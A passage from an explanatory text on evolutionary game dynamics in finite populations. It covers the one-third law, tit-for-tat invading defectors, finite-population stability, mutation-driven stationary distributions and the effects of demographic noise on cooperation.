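Ohtsuki and colleagues then counted how often mutants and residents meet each type, weighting each state by its effective steps. A mutant meets mutants and residents in the ratio N−2 to 2N−1, and a resident meets them in the ratio N+1 to 2N−4. In a large population, both ratios approach one to two, so both types meet residents about twice as often as mutants during an invasion attempt. Their average payoffs are then about (a + 2b)/3 for A and (c + 2d)/3 for B. Weak selection barely changes how often the population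 visits each state, so A is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant exactly when its average payoff during the attempt is higher than B's.

The same result can be written in terms of the replicator equation. If dx/dt = x r(x), where r(x) is the growth rate per A-player, selection favours a single A-player if the average of r(x) over all shares x from 0 to 1 is positive. This version also covers payoffs that are not linear in x. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that it could make experiments easier. Measuring ρ directly would require a number of invasion trials on the order of the population size, whereas the average of r(x) could be estimated from growth rates at a few shares. With linear payoffs, a single measurement at a share of one third would be enough.

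In games among three or more players, payoffs generally don't change linearly with the mutant's frequency, so their value at a frequency of one third can no longer be used in place of their average. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that the condition for a mutant to take over with more than the neutral probability then doesn't depend explicitly on the equilibrium point.

### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

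Tit-for-tat is a strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Nowak and colleagues put a single tit-for-tat player into a population that always defects, using the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

| Payoff to the row player | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
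|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | a = 30 | b = 9 |
| Always defect | c = 14 | d = 10 |

Against a defector, tit-for-tat scores one point less than another defector would, because it cooperates in the first round. Against another tit-for-tat player, it scores 16 points more than a defector would. Repetition has therefore turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game with x* = 1/17, or about 6%. Always defecting is still an ESS, and under the replicator equation tit-for-tat dies out if its share starts below x*. But x* is far below one third, so weak selection favours a single tit-for-tat player if the population is large enough. With α = 14 and β = 43, N must be above 43/14, or about 3.1, so four individuals are enough.

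The required number of rounds falls as the population grows. The average must exceed 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and three in a very large population.

Nowak and colleagues found that, at a fixed selection intensity, Nρ rises with population size and then falls. The rise and fall can be pronounced, as the exact formula for the Moran process shows at w = 0.1.

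| Population size | Tit-for-tat players needed to out-earn defectors | Chance that one takes over | Nρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 32% | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 590 | Less than one in a billion | 0.000006 |

In very small populations, a tit-for-tat player substantially raises its competitors' average payoff by cooperating with them. When one tit-for-tat player faces two defectors, each defector plays half its games against it, which raises the defectors' average from 10 to 12, while tit-for-tat earns 9. In a population of 100, one tit-for-tat player raises the defectors' average only to 10.04. In very large populations, tit-for-tat has to spread by luck to hundreds of players, against selection, before it earns more than defection. In intermediate populations, a single tit-for-tat player adds little to the defectors'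 average, and a short run of luck can carry the strategy past x*.

Even in the population of 100, 96% of lone tit-for-tat players fail to take over. But Nowak and colleagues showed that one reciprocator can be enough if such mutants keep arising, whereas earlier explanations required several to arise together, or in a cluster, to get over the invasion barrier.

### One-shot cooperation stays at a disadvantage

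Repetition is essential to this result. In the one-shot donation game, where b and c are again the benefit and the cost, the weak-selection expansion becomes

Nρ ≈ 1 − (w/2)[b + c(N−1)]

for a lone cooperator. This is below 1 at every population size. A larger benefit makes matters worse, because a lone cooperator's help always goes to defectors.

Stronger selection does not change the verdict. A defector always earns δ = c + b/(N−1) more than a cooperator, whatever the mix, and for constant payoff differences Traulsen and Hauert give an exact result under the Fermi rule. For a lone cooperator it is

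ρ = (e^(βδ) − 1)/(e^(βδN) − 1)

where β is now the selection intensity. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and N = 100, the cooperator takes over 0.77% of the time at β = 0.01, against 1% by chance alone. At β = 0.1 this falls to 0.03%, and at β = 1 to about 5 in 10²³. Drift gives cooperators a real chance in small populations or under very weak selection, but that chance is always smaller than a neutral mutant's.

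Selection in a finite population can work against helpers even when they give up no payoff to help. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) analyses a game in which everyone earns 3 from meeting an A-player and 1 from meeting a B-player, so A-players in effect help others for free. The replicator equation predicts no change, since both strategies earn the same at every mix. In a finite population, however, A-players earn slightly less than B-players. When fitness equals payoff, a lone A-player takes over with probability 1/(2N), half the chance of a neutral mutant, and a lone B-player with probability 3/(2N). Although the payoff difference shrinks as N grows, selection has correspondingly more time to act on it, so the A-player's chance is half the neutral value at every population size.

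### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

An ESS resists invasion when mutants are rare. Always defecting passes that test against tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat can still replace it with an advantage. Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition for a population of size N. A resident strategy B is an ESS_N if, against every other strategy A,

- a single A-player has lower fitness than the B-players, which requires b(N−1) < c + d(N−2), and
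- the fixation probability of a single A-player is below 1/N. Under weak selection, this requires a(N−2) + b(2N−1) < c(N+1) + d(2N−4).

In a population of two, both conditions reduce to b < c because the players meet only each other, and the one with the higher payoff has the advantage. In a large coordination game, the conditions become b < d (the ordinary requirement for an ESS) and x* > 1/3. The traditional definition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient in small populations, and necessary but not sufficient in large ones.

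Nowak and colleagues give two examples in which the stable strategy changes as the population grows.

| Traditional prediction | Small populations | Intermediate populations | Larger populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are ESSs | Only B is stable (N = 2 to 12) | Both are stable (13 to 52) | Only A is stable (53 or more) |
| B dominates A | Only A is stable (N = 2 to 17) | Both are stable (18 to 21) | Only B is stable (22 or more) |

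The second example is more surprising because A earns less than B against either opponent but is still the only stable strategy in a population of 17. A-players hurt their opponents more than themselves. This behaviour, which biologists call spite, helps A-players in a small population because their opponents make up a large part of the competition.

Selection can favor a mutant's invasion but not its replacement of the residents, or the reverse. Taylor and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions about any pair of strategies: whether each can invade the other, meaning that a lone mutant has higher fitness than the residents, and whether each has a better chance of replacing the other than a neutral mutant would. Only eight of the 16 combinations of answers are possible.

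| Which strategy can invade? | Which can have a better than neutral chance of replacing the other? |
|---|---|
| A only | A only |
| B only | B only |
| Both | A only, B only or both |
| Neither | A only, B only or neither |

If A can invade B and B cannot invade A, A has the higher fitness at every mix of the two, so its chance of replacing B is above 1/N. If each can invade the other, or neither can, the advantage changes sign as A spreads, and whether A's chance is above 1/N depends on the size of the payoffs on either side of that change.

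One payoff table can produce most of these scenarios as the population size N changes. Suppose A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 and 1. A earns slightly more against either opponent, so the replicator equation predicts that it takes over. With fitness equal to payoff, Taylor and colleagues found that up to N = 21, selection favours B invading and replacing A, and opposes A invading and replacing B. From 22 to 30, neither strategy can invade, but selection still favours B replacing A. From 31 to 50, selection opposes both replacements. From 51 to 101, selection favours A replacing B, although A still cannot invade. From 102 onwards, selection favours A in both invasion and replacement, and opposes B in both. The smaller A's payoff margin, the larger the population must be before the infinite-population prediction holds.

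A large population does not always make the second condition, resistance to replacement, unnecessary, although many biologists assume it does, at least for mutants that differ only slightly from the residents. In *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, Molina and Earn (2021) studied snowdrift games in which members of a group choose how much to contribute to a shared benefit. For every finite population size, they found benefits and costs for which a slightly different contribution does worse while rare but still has a better than neutral chance of taking over. In some games, whether such a mutant has a better than neutral chance depends on the selection process, however large the population is. They also identified a class of games in which resistance to invasion guarantees resistance to replacement in large populations under any selection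 process.

With more than two strategies, the ESS_N test compares the resident with one rival at a time, but several mutant types may be present together. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) shows that, with three strategies on regular networks, the initial mix of mutants affects what happens to the resident. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) extends the weak-selection calculation to several types in the Moran process.

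### How weak selection has to be

In another example from Taylor and colleagues, the one-third law fails when selection is not weak. A earns 2.9 against A and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against B, so x* is 2/9, which is below one third. Under weak selection, selection favors A replacing B in every population larger than six. When fitness equals payoff, selection favors this replacement only for N from 10 to 76. In larger populations, it opposes both A replacing B and B replacing A.

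Whether the one-third law holds depends on Nw, the product of population size and selection intensity, as does the accuracy of the replicator equation. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, showed that the law holds when Nw is much smaller than 1, and that it applies to a small group of mutants as well as to a single one. As Nw grows, the threshold that x* must be below for A to have an advantage falls towards zero. At intermediate values of Nw, the threshold depends on all the payoffs, so no single number replaces one third. When Nw is much larger than 1, selection never favours replacing one strict Nash equilibrium with another, and the traditional ESS is again the right concept.

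In a population of 10,000 with w = 0.1, Nw is 1,000 and a lone tit-for-tat player has practically no chance of taking over. With w = 0.00001, Nw is 0.1 and its chance is about 1.2 times a neutral mutant's. Using the law therefore requires selection weaker than 1/N as well as a large population.

The order in which theorists take limits changes the result. In *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, Sample and Allen (2016) compared letting the selection strength w go to zero before the population size N grows with letting N grow first. The simplest case is a mutant with a constant fitness advantage s.

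| Limit taken first | Fixation probability for small s > 0 | Numerical example with s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak selection | 1/N + s/2 | N = 100: 1.05%, against 1% for a neutral mutant |
| Large population | s | N = 10,000: 0.1%, against 0.01% for a neutral mutant |

In this case, selection favours the mutant whichever limit is taken first. In games, the order can change whether selection favours the mutant. If weak selection comes first, A must satisfy a + 2b > c + 2d, which is the one-third law. If large N comes first, then apart from borderline cases A must be able to invade (b > d) and must also satisfy a + b > c + d. Neither strategy can invade in a coordination game, so selection favours neither mutant in this order. Outside borderline cases, the order does not affect which strategy has the higher fixation probability. A is more likely to replace B than B is to replace A when a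 + b > c + d.

Nowak and colleagues had already proved that, for any given payoffs and any fixed w above zero, the chance of replacing a strict Nash equilibrium falls to zero as N grows. But at any particular population size, the chance can still be large for some payoffs. Suppose that B is a strict Nash equilibrium, two A-players earn an enormous payoff from each other, and B-players earn nothing from A-players. If the first A-player reproduces once before it dies, A is almost certain to take over. Under weak selection, A takes over about half the time, however large the population, provided that the payoff is large enough.

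Later work has kept the distinction. For example, *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* specifies that it takes the limit in which wN goes to zero, because the relation between the two limits can change the conditions for cooperation.

### Update rules that preserve the law

Within its limits, the one-third law holds for other processes besides the Moran process, including linear pairwise comparison, the Fermi rule and the Wright–Fisher process, in which a random sample of everyone's offspring replaces the entire population at once. Lessard and Ladret proved it for a broad class of processes from population genetics in which reproductive success does not differ too much between types.

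Under all these rules, a small payoff difference has a proportionally small effect. Wu and colleagues showed that the law holds for every pairwise comparison rule in which players with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and a slight payoff difference changes the copying probability in proportion. It also holds for every version of the Moran process in which fitness initially rises in proportion to payoff. The choice of rule changes only the effective strength of selection, and rescaling w or β removes that difference.

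Some update rules break the one-third law. If the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−(βΔπ)³)), where Δπ is the role model's payoff advantage, a tenfold smaller payoff difference has a thousandfold smaller effect. The mutant's chance then depends on an average of cubed payoff differences, and the sign of that average generally does not change at x* = 1/3. Setting fitness to 1 + (βπ)³ in the Moran process also breaks the law. If players copy only those who earn more, there is no weak-selection limit, because even the smallest payoff difference fully determines the direction of change.

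## Which strategy prevails when mutation continues

Without mutation, a strategy that dies out never returns. With mutation, each newborn or imitator has a small probability of switching to another strategy. This occasionally introduces a cooperator into a population of defectors, or a defector into a population of cooperators, so no state is absorbing. In the long run, the population spends a definite fraction of its time at each mix of strategies, whatever mix it started from. These fractions make up the stationary distribution. The replicator equation instead gives the rest point that a population reaches from a particular start.

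With two strategies, the stationary distribution is easy to calculate. Over a long period, the number of cooperators must rise from k to k+1 as often as it falls from k+1 to k. If p_k is the fraction of time with k cooperators, then

p_k T+(k) = p_{k+1} T−(k+1)

where the step probabilities T+ and T− now include mutation. Each p_k gives the next, and together they must add up to 1.

In a Moran process with mutation but no selection, every number of cooperators from 0 to N is equally common in the long run if offspring switch strategy with probability 1/(N+2), about 1% in a population of 100. Full cooperation and full defection are the most common states when mutation is rarer, and an even mix is the most common when mutation is more frequent.

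### The rare-mutation method

When mutation is rare enough, one mutant's strategy has either taken over or died out before the next mutant appears. The population is then almost always at a pure state, in which everyone uses the same strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that a small calculation gives the share of time at each pure state:

1. List the pure states, one for each strategy.
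2. For each pair of strategies i and j, use the fixation formula to find ρ(i→j), the chance that a single j-player takes over a population of i-players.
3. Multiply ρ(i→j) by the rate at which i-players mutate into j-players. The result is the rate at which the population moves from all-i to all-j.
4. Find the shares of time at which the flow into each pure state equals the flow out of it.

The calculation leaves out mixes of three or more strategies because, when the mutation probability ε is small, the population spends a fraction of order ε of its time at mixes of two strategies and far less at mixes of three. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, extended the proof to processes in which some pure states may be unreachable from others.

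For two strategies that mutate into each other equally often, step 4 gives the share of time at all-A as

p_A = ρ(B→A) / (ρ(B→A) + ρ(A→B))

In the donation game with b = 1, c = 0.5 and N = 100 under the Fermi rule, a lone cooperator has a 0.77% chance of taking over at β = 0.01, and a lone defector has a 1.27% chance. Everyone therefore cooperates for 0.77/(0.77 + 1.27), or 38%, of the time. The replicator equation predicts no cooperation, and pure chance would give 50%. At β = 0.1, everyone cooperates only 0.6% of the time.

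Fudenberg and Imhof also worked through a game with three strategies, each of which is a strict Nash equilibrium. Two players of strategy 1 earn 1 each, two players of strategy 2 earn 2.5, and two players of strategy 3 earn 4. In mixed pairs, strategy 1 earns 1 against strategy 2 and 2 against strategy 3, and both of them earn only 0.1 against it. Strategies 2 and 3 earn 1 from each other. Under the Moran process, with fitness equal to payoff, the shares of time are:

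| Population size | Mutation | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 50 | Equal rates | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 10 | Strategy 2 mutates 100 times less often | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | Strategy 2 mutates 100 times less often | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

In the small population, the mutation rates matter as much as the payoffs. Cutting strategy 2's mutation rate by a factor of 100 makes the population stay with strategy 2 for 100 times as long each time that strategy takes over. In the larger population, the same change hardly affects which strategy prevails, because differences in payoff produce much larger differences in the fixation probabilities.

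How rare mutation must be depends on the game. In the symmetric snowdrift game with β = 1 and N = 100, the two strategies coexist for nearly 600,000 rounds, or 60 million comparisons, so mutation would have to be much rarer than one in 60 million for the population to spend most of its time at pure states. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, point out that at any fixed mutation rate, however small, a large enough population should stay near the mixed equilibrium, as the replicator equation predicts.

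### Which of two strategies is more common

Under the Fermi rule, each step's odds T+/T− equal e^(β(π_A − π_B)). Dividing one fixation probability by the other leaves the product of these odds over all mixes, from one A-player to N−1. With the general payoffs a, b, c and d, where b and c are again not a benefit and a cost, the payoff differences add up to give

ρ(B→A)/ρ(A→B) = exp((β/2)[a(N−2) + bN − cN − d(N−2)])

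So A is more common than B in the long run if

a(N−2) + bN > cN + d(N−2)

In a large population, this condition becomes a + b > c + d, which means A earns more when the population is evenly split. In a coordination game, this makes A the risk-dominant strategy.

Accounting for continued mutation adds most to the replicator equation in the stag hunt, where the equation's predicted outcome depends on the starting share of stag hunters. The table applies the formula to a population of 100. A stag hunter paired with a hare hunter always gets 1, and the hare hunter gets 5.

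| Payoff for a shared stag | Payoff for two hare hunters | x* | Time at all-stag, β = 0.01 | Time at all-stag, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 72% | 99.99% |
| 6.5 | 2 | 2/5 | 55% | 89% |
| 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 49% | 40% |
| 6 | 3 | 2/3 | 37% | 0.5% |

In the third game, neither strategy is risk-dominant, but hare hunting is still more common because stag hunters have a small disadvantage. Each stag hunter has one fewer stag hunter to meet than each hare hunter does.

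The threshold for x* is one third in the one-third law because the law compares a mutant's chance of takeover with 1/N, and that chance depends most on payoffs early in the invasion. The threshold is one half here because the long-run shares depend on how the chances of takeover in opposite directions compare. Both takeovers pass through the same mixes of strategies, so every mix counts equally. In the second game, with β = 0.01, a lone stag hunter takes over 0.90% of the time and a lone hare hunter 0.73%. Both figures are below the neutral 1%, so selection opposes both replacements, but stag hunting is more common in the long run because a lone stag hunter is more likely to take over.

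According to Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, the same condition determines which strategy has the higher average share at any mutation rate, under a large variety of update rules. Frequent mutation keeps the population close to an even split, where A earns more if a + b > c + d, so in a large population frequent and rare mutation favour the same strategy. (In a structured population, a structure coefficient changes the weight on a and d.)

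With three or more strategies, the mutation rate can change which strategy prevails. Under weak selection and rare mutation, a strategy does well if it is strong on average in pairwise contests. Under frequent mutation, all strategies are present at once, and a strategy does well if it earns more than average against an even mix of them.

A language game by Fudenberg and colleagues shows how much the pairwise contests matter. Two speakers of language 1 earn 10 each, but when one meets a speaker of another language, both earn only 1. Speakers of languages 2 and 3 understand one another fairly well, earning 9 or 8 with their own kind and 7 or 8 across the two languages. Under the replicator equation, language 2 wins from 35% of starting mixes, the most of any language, and language 1 from 31%, the fewest. In a large finite population with rare mutation, language 1 prevails almost all the time.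 At most two languages are usually present together, so languages 2 and 3 gain little from being mutually intelligible, while language 1 is very hard to displace once everyone speaks it.

Risk dominance doesn't always determine which strategy prevails either. Fudenberg and colleagues give a coordination game in which A earns 16 against A and 8 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 24 against B. B is narrowly risk-dominant, since 1 + 24 exceeds 16 + 8, and players earn more when everyone uses B than when everyone uses A. But under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, the share of time the population spends playing A approaches 100% as the population grows. That process depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses at each mix. A lone B-player among A-players has one sixteenth of their fitness, while a lone A-player among B-players has one third. In large populations, the strategy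 that prevails is the one whose payoff has the higher average logarithm across all mixes, here 2.47 for A and 2.32 for B. Under weak selection, payoff differences matter instead of ratios, and B is more common in any population larger than 16.

In *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2007) give conditions under which a single equilibrium prevails, for a class of imitation processes and games with any finite number of strategies.

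### Cycles that linger at tit-for-tat

A finite population can spend most of its time at a strategy that is not a strict equilibrium, even when the game has one. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. Their model subtracts a small amount c from tit-for-tat's payoff for the complexity of keeping track of the other player's moves, and each strategy mutates into each of the other two with the same probability μ. Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, but the population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, and its time average could be concentrated entirely on tit-for-tat.

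The rare-mutation method shows why the population lingers there. Take the earlier ten-round game under the Moran process, with w = 0.1, N = 100 and no complexity cost. The cycle has three stages:

- A lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors 4.0% of the time.
- A lone unconditional cooperator takes over a population of tit-for-tat players 1% of the time. The two strategies earn the same from each other, so only chance can replace one with the other.
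- A lone defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators about 35% of the time.

Defectors are so unlikely to take over a tit-for-tat population directly that this route doesn't affect the result. The drift away from tit-for-tat is the slowest stage, so the population spends most of its time playing tit-for-tat.

| Population size | Cost of tit-for-tat per ten-round game | Time at tit-for-tat | Time at always defect | Time at always cooperate |
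|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 71% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0 | Under 0.001% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.001% |

In this example, the result depends strongly on both the cost and the population size. The cost of 0.8 is less than 3% of what two tit-for-tat players earn from each other, but it makes tit-for-tat easier to replace and slower to invade. In the population of 10,000, a lone tit-for-tat player has almost no chance of taking over, so the population almost never leaves defection.

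The cycle can also occur in an infinite population. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added mutation to the replicator equation for the same three strategies in an endlessly repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without mutation, any positive complexity cost led to full defection. With mutation, some combinations of cost and mutation rate produced a permanent cycle through the three strategies, even when just one strategy mutated into just one other. When the only mutation was from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, full defection was also stable, so the starting mix determined whether the population cycled or ended up defecting.

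Mistakes can drive the same cycle. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection can lead to a long run of retaliation, whereas unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* includes such errors. In its population of 100, a single tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors 1.3% of the time. Unconditional cooperators then easily invade, and defectors invade them in turn. The paper also includes the fourth and last deterministic strategy that responds only to the other player's previous move. This strategy cooperates only after the other player defects, and it can also exploit unconditional cooperators.

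The choice of strategies is therefore an assumption of the model. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* uses the same three strategies to illustrate the principle that a strategy set should be unbiased and its members computationally equivalent. Of the three, only tit-for-tat needs memory, and it needs to remember just one move. The assumption that mutation is rare also affects the results. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that intermediate mutation rates raise cooperation in repeated games.

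### Stochastic stability and the wait for it

Economists developed a similar method to choose between several strict equilibria, which most refinements of Nash equilibrium cannot do. *Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Cabrales, 2000) traces the approach to Foster and Young (1990), who added continual random shocks to the replicator equation. In the models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993), newcomers replace some of the players and start with a random strategy. All three works examine the long-run distribution as the noise goes to zero. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in that limit.

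When players choose the best reply except when they make mistakes, we can find these states by counting mistakes. In the stag hunt with a shared stag worth 8 and a population of 100, if everyone hunts hare, 25 players must switch to stag by mistake before stag becomes the best reply for the rest. Moving the population from stag to hare takes 75 mistakes. If each mistake has probability ε, these shifts have probabilities of order ε^25 and ε^75, respectively. As ε goes to zero, the fraction of time the population spends hunting stag, the risk-dominant choice, therefore approaches one.

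The wait can be very long. If each player errs independently with probability 5% a day, the chance that at least 25 of 100 hare hunters err on the same day is about 2 in 100 billion, so the switch to stag hunting takes about 150 million years on average. Until then, the starting point determines which strategy most players use, as in the replicator equation.

The switch can be much faster under imitation, because a lone mutant's strategy may spread one player at a time, but stronger selection slows it down. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, about one lone stag hunter in 150 takes over the same population. If a new one appears every 1,000 days and a round lasts a day, the switch takes about 400 years. With β = 1, only about one in 10 million takes over, and the switch takes nearly 30 million years. Stronger selection and larger populations thus make the long-run prediction more certain but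 delay the predicted outcome.

Local interaction can shorten the wait for the risk-dominant strategy to take over. Fudenberg and Imhof discuss a model by Glenn Ellison in which an odd number of players stand in a ring and each plays only with the two nearest neighbours. A player whose neighbours use different strategies prefers the risk-dominant one, so it can spread around the whole ring after a single mistake.

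The prediction also depends on how likely each kind of mistake is. Bergin and Lipman showed that the result of Kandori and colleagues changes if some mistakes become infinitely less likely than others as noise vanishes. In the stag hunt above, suppose that stag hunters err with probability ε but hare hunters only with probability ε⁴. The population then leaves hare hunting with a probability of order ε^100 and stag hunting with a probability of order ε^75, so as ε approaches zero it spends almost all its time hunting hare instead of stag.

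Which strategy prevails also depends on the source of the noise. Cabrales modelled shocks that hit everyone using a strategy at once, such as a change in the law that makes it more costly. In games with two players and two strategies, these shocks select the same equilibrium as the random newcomers of Kandori and colleagues. But Cabrales constructed a game with more than two players in which the newcomers lead to an equilibrium worse for everyone, while the common shocks lead to the better one if the number of players is large enough.

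## Populations whose size changes

The Moran process and the imitation rules keep N constant, so a population of defectors is as large as a population of cooperators, however little its members earn. If births and deaths are separate events whose rates depend on payoffs, population size changes along with the mix of strategies. A chance loss of cooperators may then shrink the population, and chance has more effect in a smaller population.

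When the population size can change, demographic noise (the randomness of individual births and deaths) can favour one strategy on average. Suppose a population has 50 cooperators and 50 defectors. If ten defectors die, the cooperators' share rises to 55.6%, and if ten more are born instead, it falls to 45.5%. The average of these two shares is 50.5%, so random changes in the number of defectors raise the cooperators' average share. Random changes in the number of cooperators lower it by the same amount. The two effects cancel if both numbers fluctuate equally, but cooperators gain if the number of defectors fluctuates more.

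### Producers of a public good

Cooperators can also benefit from demographic noise because they support a larger population. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled microbes in a habitat of area A. Producers release a substance that helps every microbe nearby to reproduce, as some yeast cells do with their sugar-splitting enzyme. Non-producers use the substance but don't make it. Let x and y be the numbers of producers and non-producers per unit of area, and q the amount of the substance. Without noise,

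dx/dt = x[g(1−ε) + rq − κ(x+y)]

dy/dt = y[g + rq − κ(x+y)]

dq/dt = px − δq

Here g is the baseline birth rate, and ε is the fraction of it that producers give up. The substance speeds up reproduction at rate r, forms at rate p per producer, and decays at rate δ. Crowding causes deaths at rate κ. Non-producers grow faster than producers by εg whatever the mix of the two types, so they take over. The population then shrinks because no producers are left to make the substance.

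In a finite habitat, each equation also has a noise term proportional to 1/√A. If the cost ε is small, the mix of types changes much more slowly than the population size and the amount of the substance. After a disturbance, these two quickly return to the levels that the current mix supports, so a single variable is enough to describe the population:

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K)[F(x) − ε] + noise

K is the density of a population containing only producers. The −ε term is the selection against producers that the noise-free equations predict, and F(x) is the average effect of noise. Let N_P be the average size of a population of producers and N_0 the average size of a population of non-producers. F(x) is positive if N_P is larger than N_0, and it equals 2(1/N_0 − 1/N_P) when producers are rare.

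The source of this push is clearest when production costs nothing. A type's chance of taking over is then simply its share of the population. A lone producer among non-producers starts with a share of about 1/N_0, while a lone non-producer among producers starts with only about 1/N_P. When production has a cost, the chance that producers take over from a share f is

(e^(εN_0 f) − 1)/(e^(εN_0) − 1)

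and a lone producer is more likely to succeed than a lone non-producer if

ε < ln(N_P/N_0)/N_0

with both population sizes taken at zero cost. Constable and colleagues chose illustrative values, based partly on measurements of yeast, that give populations of 28 non-producers or 302 producers. Producers then have the advantage if the cost is below about 8.5%. The formula gives these chances of taking over:

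| Cost of production | Lone producer | Lone non-producer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 0.33% |
| 6% (the measured cost in yeast) | 1.4% | 0.68% |
| 10% | 0.68% | 0.98% |

When production has a cost of 6%, a lone producer is about twice as likely to take over as a lone non-producer, although the noise-free equations predict that non-producers always win. The cost still cuts the producer's chance to less than half what it would be if production had no cost. Selection has reversed only in the sense that producers invade more easily than non-producers do.

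The reversal disappears in large populations. If both populations grow in the same proportion, the highest cost at which producers keep their advantage falls in proportion to 1/N_0. It is 0.024% with 10,000 non-producers instead of 28. Constable and colleagues therefore expect non-producers to win in well-mixed yeast cultures. Dividing a large population into many small patches with little migration preserves the reversal. It also doubles the highest cost at which producers keep their advantage, because patches of producers also send out more migrants.

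Which type has the advantage also depends on the starting numbers. If the habitat begins with equal numbers of both types, neither has an advantage at zero cost, and non-producers have the advantage at any positive cost.

The comparison also assumes that lone invaders arrive equally often in both populations. This may be true of migrants but is unlikely for mutants. If every individual is equally likely to mutate, 302 producers give rise to more than ten times as many mutants as 28 non-producers. At zero cost, this difference exactly cancels the producers' advantage. At any positive cost, the rare-mutation method then implies that the population spends more time without producers than with them.

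### When payoffs determine survival

Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), in *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, linked population size directly to a payoff table. In their model, all individuals reproduce and die at constant rates, with a difference of r between the two. They also compete in pairs, and an individual that earns π from an encounter dies in it at a rate proportional to 1/(πM), where M sets the scale of the population. If cooperators earn a from cooperators and b from defectors, and defectors earn c and d, the limit for large populations is

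dx/dt = x(r − x/(aM) − y/(bM))

dy/dt = y(r − x/(cM) − y/(dM))

where x and y are now the numbers of cooperators and defectors. These are the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model in ecology. Cooperators on their own level off at aMr individuals and defectors at dMr.

The same strategies dominate, coexist or exclude each other as in the replicator equation, but they can coexist in very different proportions. In one snowdrift game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a lone cooperator earns 0.5, the defector facing it earns 1.5, and two defectors earn 0.05 each. The replicator equation predicts 47% cooperators. With Mr = 1,000, the equations above predict 964 cooperators and 18 defectors, or 98% cooperators. The share is higher because individuals with low payoffs are more likely to die, and a defector that meets another defector is ten times as likely to die as a cooperator that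 meets a defector. Noise does not cause the difference, since the share is the same however large M is.

Demographic noise can then easily eliminate the remaining 2%, a group of 18 defectors, leaving a population of about 1,000 cooperators. If the cooperators died out instead, only about 50 defectors would remain. Such a small population is much more likely to disappear, which cannot happen in a model with constant N. Every population in the variable-size model eventually goes extinct, but the expected time until extinction grows rapidly with M.

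These results depend on payoffs affecting deaths. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which payoffs affect births. Without noise, the shares follow the same path as in the replicator equation, at a speed proportional to the population size. But a population with only one strategy either dies out or grows without limit, so they rejected this version as biologically unrealistic.

### Variance in offspring number

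Cooperators can gain from noise even when both types have the same baseline birth rate and the environment supports equally many of each. Wang, Su and colleagues studied the donation game in *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022). In their model, an individual with payoff π has on average B + sπ offspring per unit of time, with a variance of v₁B + v₂sπ. B is the baseline birth rate, s is the selection intensity, and v₁ and v₂ determine how variable births are. If offspring are born one at a time and at random, v₁ and v₂ are both 1. Crowding keeps the population near its carrying capacity, M.

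When the population has n members and a share p of them cooperate, this share changes at an average rate of

scp(1−p)(v₂/n − 1)

The −1 gives the usual decline of cooperation under the replicator equation. The v₂/n term comes from the asymmetry in the example of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors. Defectors earn more, so their offspring numbers vary more, and this raises the cooperators' average share. Because n soon settles near M, selection favours cooperators if v₂ is greater than M. From a starting share p, the chance that cooperators take over is approximately

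p + sc(v₂ − M)p(1−p)/((v₁+1)B)

Once v₂ exceeds M, a higher cost of cooperating improves the cooperators' chances, because it widens the gap in variance.

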